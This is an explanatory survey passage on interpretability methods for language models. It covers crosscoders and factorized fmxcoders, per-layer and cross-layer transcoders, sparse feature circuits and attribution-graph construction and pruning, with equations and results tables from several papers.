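Decoder norms only describe which layers a latent writes to. Demou and colleagues also measured which layers it reads from, and concluded that standard crosscoders mostly fail to find features that involve many layers. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight neighbouring layers in the middle of GPT-2 small, Pythia 410M, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK kept an average of 64 latents active per token.

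Their norm coherence divides the sum of a latent's decoder norms by the largest of them:

$$c_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert}{\max_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert}$$

It is 1 if the latent writes to a single layer and 8 if it writes equally strongly to all eight. For functional coherence, they set the crosscoder's input from one layer to zero, leave the other layers as they are, and measure how much the latent's activation changes:

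$$S_i^\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\frac{f_i(x) - f_i(x \text{ without layer } \ell)}{f_i(x) + \epsilon}\right|\,\right], \qquad c_i^{\text{func}} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over tokens, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If removing layer 12 reduces a latent's activation by 80%, removing layer 13 reduces it by 40%, and removing any other layer has no effect, its functional coherence is $(0.8 + 0.4)/0.8 = 1.5$.

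In the standard crosscoders, norm coherence averaged more than 7 and functional coherence about 2, a gap that decoder norms alone would have hidden.

Low functional coherence may not be a failure. In a weakly causal crosscoder, every latent reads from one layer by design, so its functional coherence is 1 however many layers it writes to. If a "dog" feature persists unchanged through eight layers, reading it at one is enough to know that it is present at the others. Low functional coherence would be a clear shortcoming for features that several layers produce together, because the encoder would have to collect partial signals from all of those layers. The averages don't show how many of the model's features are produced this way.

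High functional coherence is also ambiguous, because it is a ratio and doesn't show how strong the dependence is. Suppose each of eight layers contributes 1/8 to a latent's input. With no offset, the activation is 1, and removing any one layer reduces it by an eighth. With an offset of $-0.9$, the activation is 0.1, and removing any one layer switches the latent off. Both latents have a functional coherence of 8, but the first reads the same information from eight layers and depends little on any one of them, while the second depends on all eight.

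### Shared factors and hidden layers

Demou and colleagues propose a modified crosscoder, the fmxcoder, to make latents depend on more layers. It changes how the crosscoder stores its weights, and it hides some of the input during training.

A standard crosscoder learns the encoder and decoder weights at each layer as independent numbers. Nothing in its structure links latent 30 at layer 12 to latent 30 at layer 13. An fmxcoder computes each weight from three smaller matrices. For coordinate $j$ of the activation, latent $i$ and layer $\ell$, the encoder weight is

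$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}\big(A_j\, B_i\, C_\ell\big),$$

where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of the product. For Gemma 2 2B, $A_j$ is a 12-by-545 matrix, $B_i$ is 545 by 32, and $C_\ell$ is 32 by 12. The decoder has the same form with its own matrices. All latents share the matrices $A_j$ and $C_\ell$, and only $B_i$ belongs to latent $i$. When training adjusts $B_i$ to reduce an error at layer 12, it therefore changes the latent's weights at the other seven layers too.

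Demou and colleagues describe this as a low-rank factorization, but in their main experiments it hardly reduces the number of weights, because they chose the matrix sizes to match the standard crosscoder's total. In Gemma 2 2B, $B_i$ alone has $545 \times 32 = 17{,}440$ weights, while a latent in the standard encoder has $2{,}304 \times 8 = 18{,}432$. The two counts are at least as close in the other three models. Any benefit at this size probably comes more from the way the shared matrices link the layers during training than from ruling out certain latents.

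The second change is random layer masking. For each token, the fmxcoder zeroes each layer's input independently with probability $p$, usually 0.05. It must still reconstruct the original activations of all eight layers, including the masked ones. At $p = 0.05$, about a third of tokens have at least one masked layer.

Masking penalises latents that depend on one layer. If a latent reads from a single layer and should have activation 1, masking drops it to 0 on 5% of tokens, giving a mean squared error of 0.05. If it reads an eighth of its activation from each of the eight layers, it usually loses only a small part, and the error is about 0.008. Training with masking therefore favours latents that can read the same information from several layers. This redundancy may make them more robust, but masking does not specifically favour features that several layers compute together. Training also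 resembles the functional coherence test, which measures what happens when one layer's input is set to zero.

On Pythia 410M, functional coherence stayed at about 2 with either factorization or masking alone, but roughly doubled with both. Demou and colleagues explain that masking creates pressure to use more layers, while factorization makes it easier for a latent to extend to them. Cutting the number of weights to as little as an eighth of the original worsened reconstruction but barely changed functional coherence.

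### Better latents without wider reading

According to the paper's abstract, fmxcoders do better on probing, which tests whether individual latents correspond to known categories. For each category, the researchers choose the one latent that best identifies it on training examples, then test that latent on new ones. The six sets of categories include languages, programming languages, news topics and the sentiment of product reviews. The score, F1, combines the share of true cases the latent finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

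| Average F1 (%) | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder without masking | fmxcoder with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The fmxcoder without masking has the best probing score on all four models. Masking raises functional coherence but lowers the probing score by 5 to 9 points. On Pythia 410M, where Demou and colleagues tried several masking probabilities $p$, functional coherence kept rising with $p$ while the probing score fell by up to 14 points. They describe this as a trade-off. The improvement in probing can't be due to latents that depend on more layers, since the latents in the best-scoring version depend on no more layers than those in the standard crosscoder. The main reported gain of 10 to 30 points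 over the standard crosscoder is also for the version without masking. With masking, the gain on GPT-2 small is only about 6 points.

Standard crosscoders score lower than separate SAEs on probing for three of the four models. The exception is GPT-2 small, where the standard crosscoder scores 67.6 and the SAEs 65.7. This lead comes from one task, recognising the language of parliamentary speeches, where the crosscoder scores 85.0 and the SAEs 67.4. On the other five tasks, the crosscoder is about a point behind on average.

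With or without masking, the fmxcoders have a squared error 25% to 50% lower than that of the standard crosscoder, which has the highest error of all the methods on every model. A crosscoder can be expected to do somewhat worse than SAEs, since it has to rebuild eight layers with the same 64 latents that an SAE uses for one. But the fmxcoders have the same limit and match or beat the SAEs on the three smaller models. On Gemma 2 2B, they do worse, with an error of about 2.0 compared with 1.6 for the SAEs. The large gap between the two kinds of crosscoder suggests that this procedure trained the standard one badly, and that factorization helps even when latents read from no more layers than before.

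Demou and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify latents by the tokens that activate them most. It classified between 1,195 and 3,319 latents as having a coherent meaning in the fmxcoders with masking, and between 128 and 405 in the standard crosscoders. The published counts don't include an fmxcoder without masking, so we can't tell which of the two changes made the difference. Within a single fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B, examples with high functional coherence include latents for US states and cities and for words of advocacy such as "lobbying". Examples with low functional coherence include latents for digits and closing brackets. These examples come from the two extremes of the range. The contrast fits the idea that one layer is enough to recognise a token while recognising its meaning benefits from several, but it doesn't show that several layers built the meaning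 together.

All the main results come from one training run per model and variant. A 30-point gap on Gemma 2 2B is unlikely to be due to the random seed, but the masked fmxcoder's 3-point lead over the SAEs on Pythia 410M could be. The experiments also cover only eight layers in the middle of each network, such as layers 9 to 16 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B, so a feature with a coherence of 7 could last for a third of the model or for all of it.

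### How crosscoder latents combine

A crosscoder's loss, like an SAE's, has no term for how one latent affects another. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures what this leaves unexplained in a small language model trained on children's stories. Its acausal crosscoder covers 17 places before and after the attention and MLP blocks. The method multiplies the decoder directions of the latents active just before an MLP by the MLP's input weights, which gives each latent's contribution to each neuron's input.

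On average, the largest contribution made up only 30% of the total by absolute value. In one experiment on the second layer, the researchers kept only the largest contribution at each neuron, which preserved just 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction had recovered. A typical neuron's input therefore depends on several latents, as it does for the "hot dog" neuron. A list of latents doesn't contain these combinations, even if it covers every layer.

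The researchers then added a penalty on all contributions except the largest at each neuron. With a moderate penalty, the largest contributions alone preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance. The penalty makes the MLP easier to approximate one latent at a time, but it changes only the crosscoder, not the language model. If the "hot dog" neuron still has to detect a combination, the crosscoder can satisfy the penalty with a latent for "dog preceded by *hot*" before the MLP. The neuron would then seem to receive one feature and pass it on, hiding the step in which the model combined two.

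## Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents write to later layers

SAEs and most crosscoders reconstruct activations but don't model the step in which an MLP computes a "food" feature from "dog" and "preceded by *hot*". A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that takes the MLP's input and predicts its output. The nonlinear step therefore happens inside the dictionary, where researchers can examine it one latent at a time.

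### Predicting an MLP's output from its input

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the first to explore this idea in detail, although others had proposed it earlier. They train a separate transcoder for each MLP. If $x$ is the MLP's input, the transcoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

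and training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

A transcoder is itself an MLP, usually much wider than the original but with only a few neurons active on any token.

In the original MLP, hundreds of neurons might each help compute "hot dog, the food" while also helping compute other features. A transcoder could compute it with one latent, which takes "dog" ($a$) and "preceded by *hot*" ($b$) as inputs, computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, and writes the food direction.

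This also simplifies the connections between layers. Suppose latent $i$ in one transcoder has the decoder direction $d_i$, and latent $j$ in a later transcoder has the encoder direction $e_j$. Through the residual stream, latent $i$ directly adds

$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of latent $j$. The activation $z_i$ varies from token to token, but the dot product is the same on all text. Between two SAE latents, the corresponding number depends on which MLP neurons happen to be active. Context still matters with transcoders, because "dog" always adds 1 to the input of the "food" latent, but the latent fires only if "hot" is there too. Latent $i$ can also affect latent $j$ indirectly, through attention heads or through latents in the layers between.

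Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could learn from the connections between latents. They picked latents at random from a transcoder in the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers and tried to work out what each one responds to without seeing any text. They could look up which latents were active and how strongly the latents were connected. For latents in the first layer, they could also multiply a latent's encoder direction by every token's embedding to find the tokens that would activate it most.

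In one case, the latent got input from first-layer latents for semicolons, for years such as 1973 and for an opening bracket. It also got input from a middle-layer latent for surnames, which had strong connections from one latent for Eastern European surnames and another for English ones. Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that the latent fires on semicolons between citations in brackets, and checking the text confirmed this. This is composition over at least two steps, from particular kinds of surname to surnames in general, and then to citations. But the check only confirms when the latent fires, so intervening on GPT-2 itself would give stronger evidence that the model takes the same steps.

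Transcoder latents were about as easy to interpret as SAE latents. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random latents from a transcoder for one MLP in Pythia 410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the same MLP's input. They read the text that most activated each latent, without knowing which kind of latent it was, and found a clear pattern for 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents.

Dunefsky and colleagues also replaced one MLP's output in GPT-2 small, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B with either a transcoder's prediction or the reconstruction from an SAE trained on that output. At the same L0, the transcoders damaged the model's predictions no more than the SAEs did, and often less. This is a good result, since the SAE's input is the very vector it has to reconstruct. However, they tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both methods, so better-tuned SAEs might have done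 better.

A transcoder can still lose part of the computation. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year, and an earlier study traced much of this ability to the MLP in layer 10. A handful of transcoder latents recovered most of the performance, while reaching the same level with the MLP's own neurons took many more of them. But even the complete transcoder performed worse than the original MLP. One latent, which raised the scores of all the years about equally, noticeably reduced the transcoder's performance.

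### One latent for several MLPs

Separate transcoders have the same problem with duplicates as separate SAEs. If the MLP of layer 6 adds 60% of the food direction and the MLP of layer 7 adds the rest, each layer's transcoder needs its own "food" latent.

Features that only persist across layers can also cause duplicate latents. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer, and Ameisen and colleagues observed this growth in their 18-layer research model. The normalisation step before each block divides by that norm, so an old feature makes up less of the input to later layers unless those layers amplify it. Each MLP that amplifies the feature needs a latent for it in its own transcoder.

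The cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which they described in March 2025, lets one latent do all of this. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream before the MLP of layer $\ell$, and $y^\ell$ that MLP's output. The activations of the latents at layer $\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\big),$$

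where JumpReLU outputs zero below a learned threshold, as in the Gemma Scope SAEs. The prediction of $y^\ell$ adds up contributions from the latents of this layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A latent has a separate decoder direction for each MLP output it writes to. For "hot dog", one latent at layer 6 could write 0.6 times the food direction to the layer 6 MLP output and 0.4 times that direction to the layer 7 MLP output. Like a crosscoder, the CLT would represent this case the same way as one in which layer 7 only amplifies what layer 6 wrote.

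All the latents train together on the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

Here $\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert$ is the joint norm of all the latent's decoder directions, and $c$ is a constant. Because $\tanh$ rises steeply near zero and then levels off at 1, the penalty is almost constant for strongly active latents, so the sum is close to the number of active latents.

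This nearly removes the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. For a single latent that should have the value 1, with a decoder norm of 1 and $c = 4$, the best activation is about $1 - 0.003\lambda$ for small $\lambda$, compared with $1 - \lambda/2$ under the L1 penalty. However, training will usually switch off a latent that should have a weak activation, such as 0.1, because that activation adds a penalty of $0.38\lambda$ and reduces the squared error by only 0.01.

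As in a crosscoder, the joint norm keeps the sparsity penalty low when a latent writes to many layers. The tanh lowers it further, so one early latent incurs a smaller penalty than several later ones. In practice, some latents write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most fall somewhere in between.

### A forward pass through the replacement model

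A trained CLT can replace all the MLPs at once. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model. It keeps the original embeddings, attention heads and output layer.

The first layer of the 18-layer model has no MLP, so the CLT covers the other 17. On "She ate a hot dog", the first layer's attention heads add their outputs to the embeddings as usual. In the next layer, attention runs again, and the CLT then computes its first set of latents from the residual stream at each token. The model multiplies each latent's decoder direction for this layer by the latent's activation, sums the results, and adds this sum to the stream in place of the MLP's output.

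One layer later, the attention heads read a stream that already contains the first prediction. The CLT computes a second set of latents from that stream, and the second prediction combines contributions from both sets. The last layer's prediction sums contributions from 17 sets of latents. The model then computes its scores for the next token from the final stream.

If the "food" latent fires at layer 6, it therefore adds part of the food direction at layer 6 and another part at layer 7. The second part is fixed once the latent fires. If attention at layer 7 removed "dog" from the stream, a layer-7 MLP that responded to "dog" would stop adding to "food", but the CLT's latent would still add the second part unless a latent at layer 7 cancelled it.

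The CLT's task is also harder in the replacement model than in training. During training, every encoder reads the original model's residual stream. In the replacement model, it reads a stream that contains the errors of all earlier predictions, which also affect the attention heads. Small errors can therefore grow across layers, as they do in a chain of SAEs.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model. They record the CLT's error at every layer and token, add it back as a constant, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. This *local* replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt however poor the CLT is, so the match is not evidence of the CLT's quality. The uncorrected replacement model tests how much of the computation the latents can do alone.

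### 153 decoder blocks instead of 17

A CLT has many more weights than a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents. Count the weights from one layer's latents to one MLP output as a block. With 17 MLPs, per-layer transcoders have 17 decoder blocks. In a CLT, the first layer's latents write to 17 outputs, the second layer's to 16, and so on down to one, which makes

$$17 + 16 + \dots + 1 = \frac{17 \times 18}{2} = 153$$

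decoder blocks. Both designs also have 17 encoder blocks of the same size. In total, the CLT has 170 blocks and the per-layer transcoders have 34, so the CLT is five times as large.

The difference grows with the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the cost of training CLTs for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models:

| Model | Latents | Training tokens | Operations | Time on one H100 GPU |
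|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | about 210 hours |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ | about 3,844 hours |

These times assume that the GPU reaches half of its theoretical speed. The first estimate comes from a rough count. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so a latent has one encoder direction and an average of 13.5 decoder directions. Each direction has 2,304 weights, one per dimension of the residual stream. Two million latents therefore need about 67 billion weights, more than twenty times as many as the language model has. Training takes about six operations per weight and token, for a total of about $4 \times 10^{20}$ operations.

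A CLT takes more compute to train than per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents, so comparing them at equal latent counts favors the CLT. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also compared them at equal training compute. CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others, because they needed far fewer latents to reach a given performance.

Two changes could make CLTs compare more favourably with per-layer transcoders. Code that skips inactive latents, which Ameisen and colleagues did not use, could in principle reduce a CLT's computation by a factor of up to half the number of layers. They also suspect that latents could share one linear map from each layer to the next instead of needing separate decoder directions. But they developed CLTs and had more reason to tune them. They accept that other groups may find per-layer transcoders easier or less compute-intensive,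 and expect that researchers can make interesting discoveries with those too.

### How much of the model a CLT reproduces

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes for the 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest ones had these results:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
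| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| L0 | 88 | 235 |

L0 counts active latents across all layers, so the small model's CLT uses only about five latents per layer on a typical token. Larger CLTs had lower errors in both models, and their latents were easier to interpret according to two automated tests. But the CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has almost twice the error of the small model's CLT, even though it has three times as many latents and uses more of them per token. A larger language model probably represents more features, and 30 million latents may cover a smaller share of them.

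In a stricter test, the 18-layer replacement model with the largest CLT chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of the test prompts. This share rose with the number of latents and was higher than for per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents. The 50% figure is for the small model, not for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was used in the Dallas example.

The 50% match isn't an estimate for ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues tested only selected tokens. They drew short passages at random from the Pile, a large public collection of text, leaving out its books, and kept only the tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with a confidence below 80%. The upper limit probably lowers the match, because it removes easy tokens, such as the second half of a common phrase, which a poor substitute might also get right. Dropping the tokens that the original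 model got wrong may raise the match, since a model is often unsure between several options there and a small error could change its first choice.

This is impressive for a model that has lost all its MLP neurons, but the latents alone still fail to reproduce the original model's prediction on half of these tokens. An average error of 11.5% per layer evidently changes many predictions once the errors add up.

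### A vision model in which both kinds did equally well

The advantage of CLTs over per-layer transcoders may not hold in other models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) tested both on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's image network is a 12-layer transformer whose tokens are patches of the image, plus a summary token whose final vector represents the whole image. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing that vector with the vectors for the names of the possible classes.

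Chatzoudis and colleagues used TopK latents, with up to 128 active per token at each layer. They replaced MLPs in a version of CLIP with large patches, let the errors accumulate through the network, and measured the share of images classified correctly in three datasets:

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.7 | 43.1 | 80.4 |
| Last five layers, all tokens: per-layer | 61.1 | 43.0 | 80.0 |
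| Last five layers, all tokens: CLT | 62.1 | 43.1 | 80.4 |
| All layers, all tokens: per-layer | 53.9 | 39.5 | 70.1 |
| All layers, all tokens: CLT | 51.1 | 39.1 | 68.9 |
| All layers, summary token only: per-layer | 61.4 | 43.2 | 80.5 |
| All layers, summary token only: CLT | 61.7 | 43.4 | 80.9 |

CLTs scored slightly higher when the substitution covered the last five layers or only the summary token. Per-layer transcoders scored slightly higher on all three datasets when it covered everything, which is the setting closest to the test on the 18-layer language model. Most of these differences are too small to mean much, since some of the substitutes scored above the original. With 12 layers, a CLT has 78 decoder blocks, compared with 12 for per-layer transcoders, but it gained little or nothing from the extra weights.

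The good results in the summary-token rows are weak evidence. In those rows the patches keep their original MLPs, so attention can keep bringing accurate information to the summary token at every layer.

The difference from the language model may be due to the number of active latents. A token here can have 1,536 (128 at each of 12 layers), compared with an average of 88 in the 18-layer language model. Sharing latents between layers helps most when few can be active in total. When each layer has its own limit, per-layer transcoders have room for duplicate latents.

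Another possible reason is that the patches may have little to share. A CLT's prediction of an MLP output is a sum of contributions from different layers, so Chatzoudis and colleagues could calculate each layer's share. If $c_{i \to j}$ is the contribution of layer $i$ to the prediction $\hat{y}_j$, its share is

$$\frac{c_{i \to j} \cdot \hat{y}_j}{\lVert \hat{y}_j \rVert^2},$$

averaged over tokens and images. The shares for one output add up to 1, and a negative share means that the layer partly cancels the others. For patches, most of each prediction came from latents at the same layer. For the summary token, it came from many layers, and several early ones contributed as much as the last or more.

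To test whether the shares identify the layers that matter, they used only some of the layers' contributions to the last MLP's output. On ImageNet-100, removing the layer with the largest share lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the four layers with the largest shares left it at 80.6%. The contrast was less clear on the other datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 59.7% without the layer with the largest share and 60.0% with only the top four. The test also shows only which layers matter to the CLT's prediction. An early layer can have a large share because its latents help predict the last MLP's output, even if the MLP itself gets its information from later layers.

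### Open tools and released CLTs

Anthropic has not released its training code or its CLTs for Claude, so other researchers have had to build their own. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes an open library that trains CLTs, writes descriptions of their latents with a language model, and displays attribution graphs, which it computes with an existing open library, Circuit-Tracer. The paper lists several earlier tools, including a library from EleutherAI for TopK CLTs and several that work only for models about the size of GPT-2.

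Draye and colleagues' largest example is a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 latents at each of 16 layers. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs and used 300 million tokens. By the same count as for Gemma, this CLT has about 20 billion weights. The latents are divided among the GPUs because the whole CLT would not fit on one. Draye and colleagues also added code that looks up only the active latents' decoder directions, the kind of code that Ameisen and colleagues had left for later. The library switches to it automatically when few enough latents are active for it to be faster than the ordinary calculation.

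Storing the training data is another obstacle. A CLT needs the input and output of every MLP for every token, which came to about 20 terabytes for this run. Lower precision and compression reduced this to about 4 terabytes, but the lower precision introduces an error of 12.5% in the activations, so the CLT learns from slightly distorted targets.

Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explain about 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, with graph scores similar to those of earlier CLTs. The unexplained 20% to 30% is roughly as much as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although a model with a billion parameters should be much easier to imitate. Draye and colleagues also tried training directly for a higher graph score instead of a lower reconstruction error, but this was unstable.

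Researchers can download a trained CLT instead of training their own. In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), an open suite of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models. According to the download page *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the suite has SAEs and per-layer transcoders for every layer of all five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has CLTs only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Researchers can compare the two kinds of transcoder on either of these two models without training either one.

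Few groups outside Anthropic have used CLTs to study a mechanism. Draye and colleagues mention a multilingual analysis and a replication of the "greater-than" mechanism, which makes GPT-2 choose a later year. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* concludes that CLTs can find interesting structure in language models with only partial guidance from a researcher. It also reports hints that sparse replacements may break a computation into different parts than other methods do.

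## Tracing how one feature is computed from others

A CLT's weights show which latents can influence one another, but not which ones did on a particular sentence. To find out, researchers estimate how much each active latent contributed to later latents and to the model's output. They first did this with separate SAEs and later with transcoders.

### Causal links between SAE latents

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) linked latents from separate SAEs by estimating their effects inside the original model. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer of Pythia 70M. They kept each SAE's reconstruction error, so they could rewrite the model's computation in terms of latents and errors without changing its output. These latents and errors are the nodes of their circuits.

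The main task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. For the input $x$ = "The teacher", let $m$ be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of a node is the change in $m$ when the model still reads "The teacher", but the node's value $a$ is replaced with $a'$, its value for "The teachers":

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid a \to a') - m(x) \;\approx\; \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a)$$

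Computing the exact effect requires a separate run of the model for each node. The approximation on the right uses the gradient, so it requires only two forward passes and one backward pass for all nodes together.

A gradient can miss the effect of a threshold. Suppose the "hot dog" neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, receives $a = 0$ for "dog" and $b = 0.9$ for "preceded by *hot*". The ReLU's input is $-0.1$, so the gradient is zero, and so is the estimated effect of switching "dog" on. The true effect is 0.9. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the input's old and new values. Between $a = 0$ and $a = 1$, nine of the points have a gradient of 1 and the other has a gradient of 0, so the average gives the correct effect, 0.9. In Pythia, the simple gradient was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual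 stream.

They estimated each link's effect on $m$ in a similar way, by multiplying the earlier node's effect on the later node by the later node's effect on $m$. For links between the residual streams of neighbouring layers, they subtracted the effects that pass through the attention block and the MLP, so that they did not count the same influence twice.

To test a circuit $C$, they fixed all other nodes at their average values and calculated its faithfulness,

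$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the complete model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the complete model. They left the earliest layers intact, because nodes there often respond to specific words that don't appear in the test sentences. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half.

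This comparison favours the SAEs because their circuits include error nodes. An error node can contain anything the SAE failed to reconstruct, whereas a latent contributes along only one direction. Removing the errors of the residual-stream SAEs severely damaged performance, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that one can't fairly compare error nodes with neurons. Their "neurons" also include single coordinates of the residual stream, and there is less reason to expect these to be meaningful. A fairer comparison is the number of nodes one must remove to destroy the model's performance. Removing a few nodes from the SAE circuits was enough, even with all the errors left in place, whereas it took hundreds of neurons in the neuron circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has since challenged the idea that neuron circuits have to be large.

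The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail was much less faithful. It covers sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". They raised the threshold for including nodes so they would have fewer to label, which left 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the relative clause and help move information about the subject's number to the end of the clause. This account of composition is plausible, but it explains only about a fifth of the model's performance on the task.

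They also used a circuit to correct a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could rely on gender, and it was 62% accurate on a balanced test set. They judged 55 of the 67 latents in its circuit irrelevant to profession, and removing those raised accuracy to 88.5%. This is good evidence that the method finds latents that matter, but it doesn't test the links between them.

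### Building an attribution graph

When transcoders replace the MLPs, the only nonlinear steps left between two latents are attention patterns and normalisation. If researchers hold these at their values for one prompt, the connections between latents become exactly linear. Dunefsky and colleagues used this approach with per-layer transcoders, as did *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024). Ameisen and colleagues extended it to CLTs. The calculation is exact only for the substitute model, whereas Marks and colleagues estimated effects in the original model.

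An attribution graph is built from the local replacement model, which adds the CLT's errors back as constants. The graph has a node for each active latent at each token position, each token's embedding, each error, and each likely next token. Error nodes contribute to later nodes but have no inputs, because the CLT doesn't capture how the errors arise.

Let $a_s$ be the activation of a source latent $s$, $d_s^\ell$ its decoder vector for the MLP output of layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ the encoder vector of a later latent $t$. The edge from $s$ to $t$ is

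$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} d_s^{\ell} \cdot J^{\ell} e_t ,$$

where the sum covers the layers that the source writes to before the target reads the stream. The matrix $J^\ell$ combines all the linear routes from the source to the target, through the residual stream and through attention heads with frozen patterns.

For two latents at the same token, with no attention or normalisation, $J^\ell$ changes nothing, so the edge is the source's activation times the sum of the overlaps between its decoder vectors and the target's encoder. If the activation is 2 and the source's two decoder vectors have overlaps of 0.3 and 0.5, the edge is $2 \times (0.3 + 0.5) = 1.6$. If the source is at an earlier token, attention has to carry the information. If a head gives that token a weight of 0.25 and turns a decoder vector into one that overlaps the target's encoder by 0.4, this route adds $2 \times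 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ to the edge.

The edges into a latent add up to its input before the threshold, so the graph doesn't show whether the latent needs all its inputs or only some. Suppose "dog" and "preceded by *hot*" each contribute 1 to the "food" latent. The latent needs both if its threshold is 1.5, but either is enough if its threshold is 0.5. The graph for "She ate a hot dog" is the same in both cases, with two edges of 1. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to look at the threshold or remove one of the inputs.

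One graph from Ameisen and colleagues shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate latents that promote the word's first letter in the right position. These lead to latents that promote "DA" and then "DAG". The word "National" has little influence in the graph, even though the model has to account for the N already in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

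### Indirect influence and pruning

About a hundred latents are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node influences the output along all paths. They replace each edge with its absolute value and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these scaled edges, $A^2$ gives the strength of paths with two edges, $A^3$ of paths with three, and so on. The total influence is

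$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from "food", 20% directly from "dog" and 20% from an error. "Food" gets 50% from "dog", 25% from "preceded by *hot*" and 25% from another error. Then "dog" has an influence of $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, "preceded by *hot*" has 0.15, and the two errors together have 0.35.

These figures measure how important a node is, not whether it makes the output more or less likely. If one path from a latent raises a word's score and another lowers it by the same amount, the two paths have no net effect, but both add to the latent's measured influence because the calculation uses absolute values.

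Pruning then removes the least influential nodes and edges. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the influence on the output, and then the most influential edges that account for 98% of what remains. The open library *circuit-tracer* has the same default settings. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For one prompt about an acronym, the graph changed as follows:

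| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
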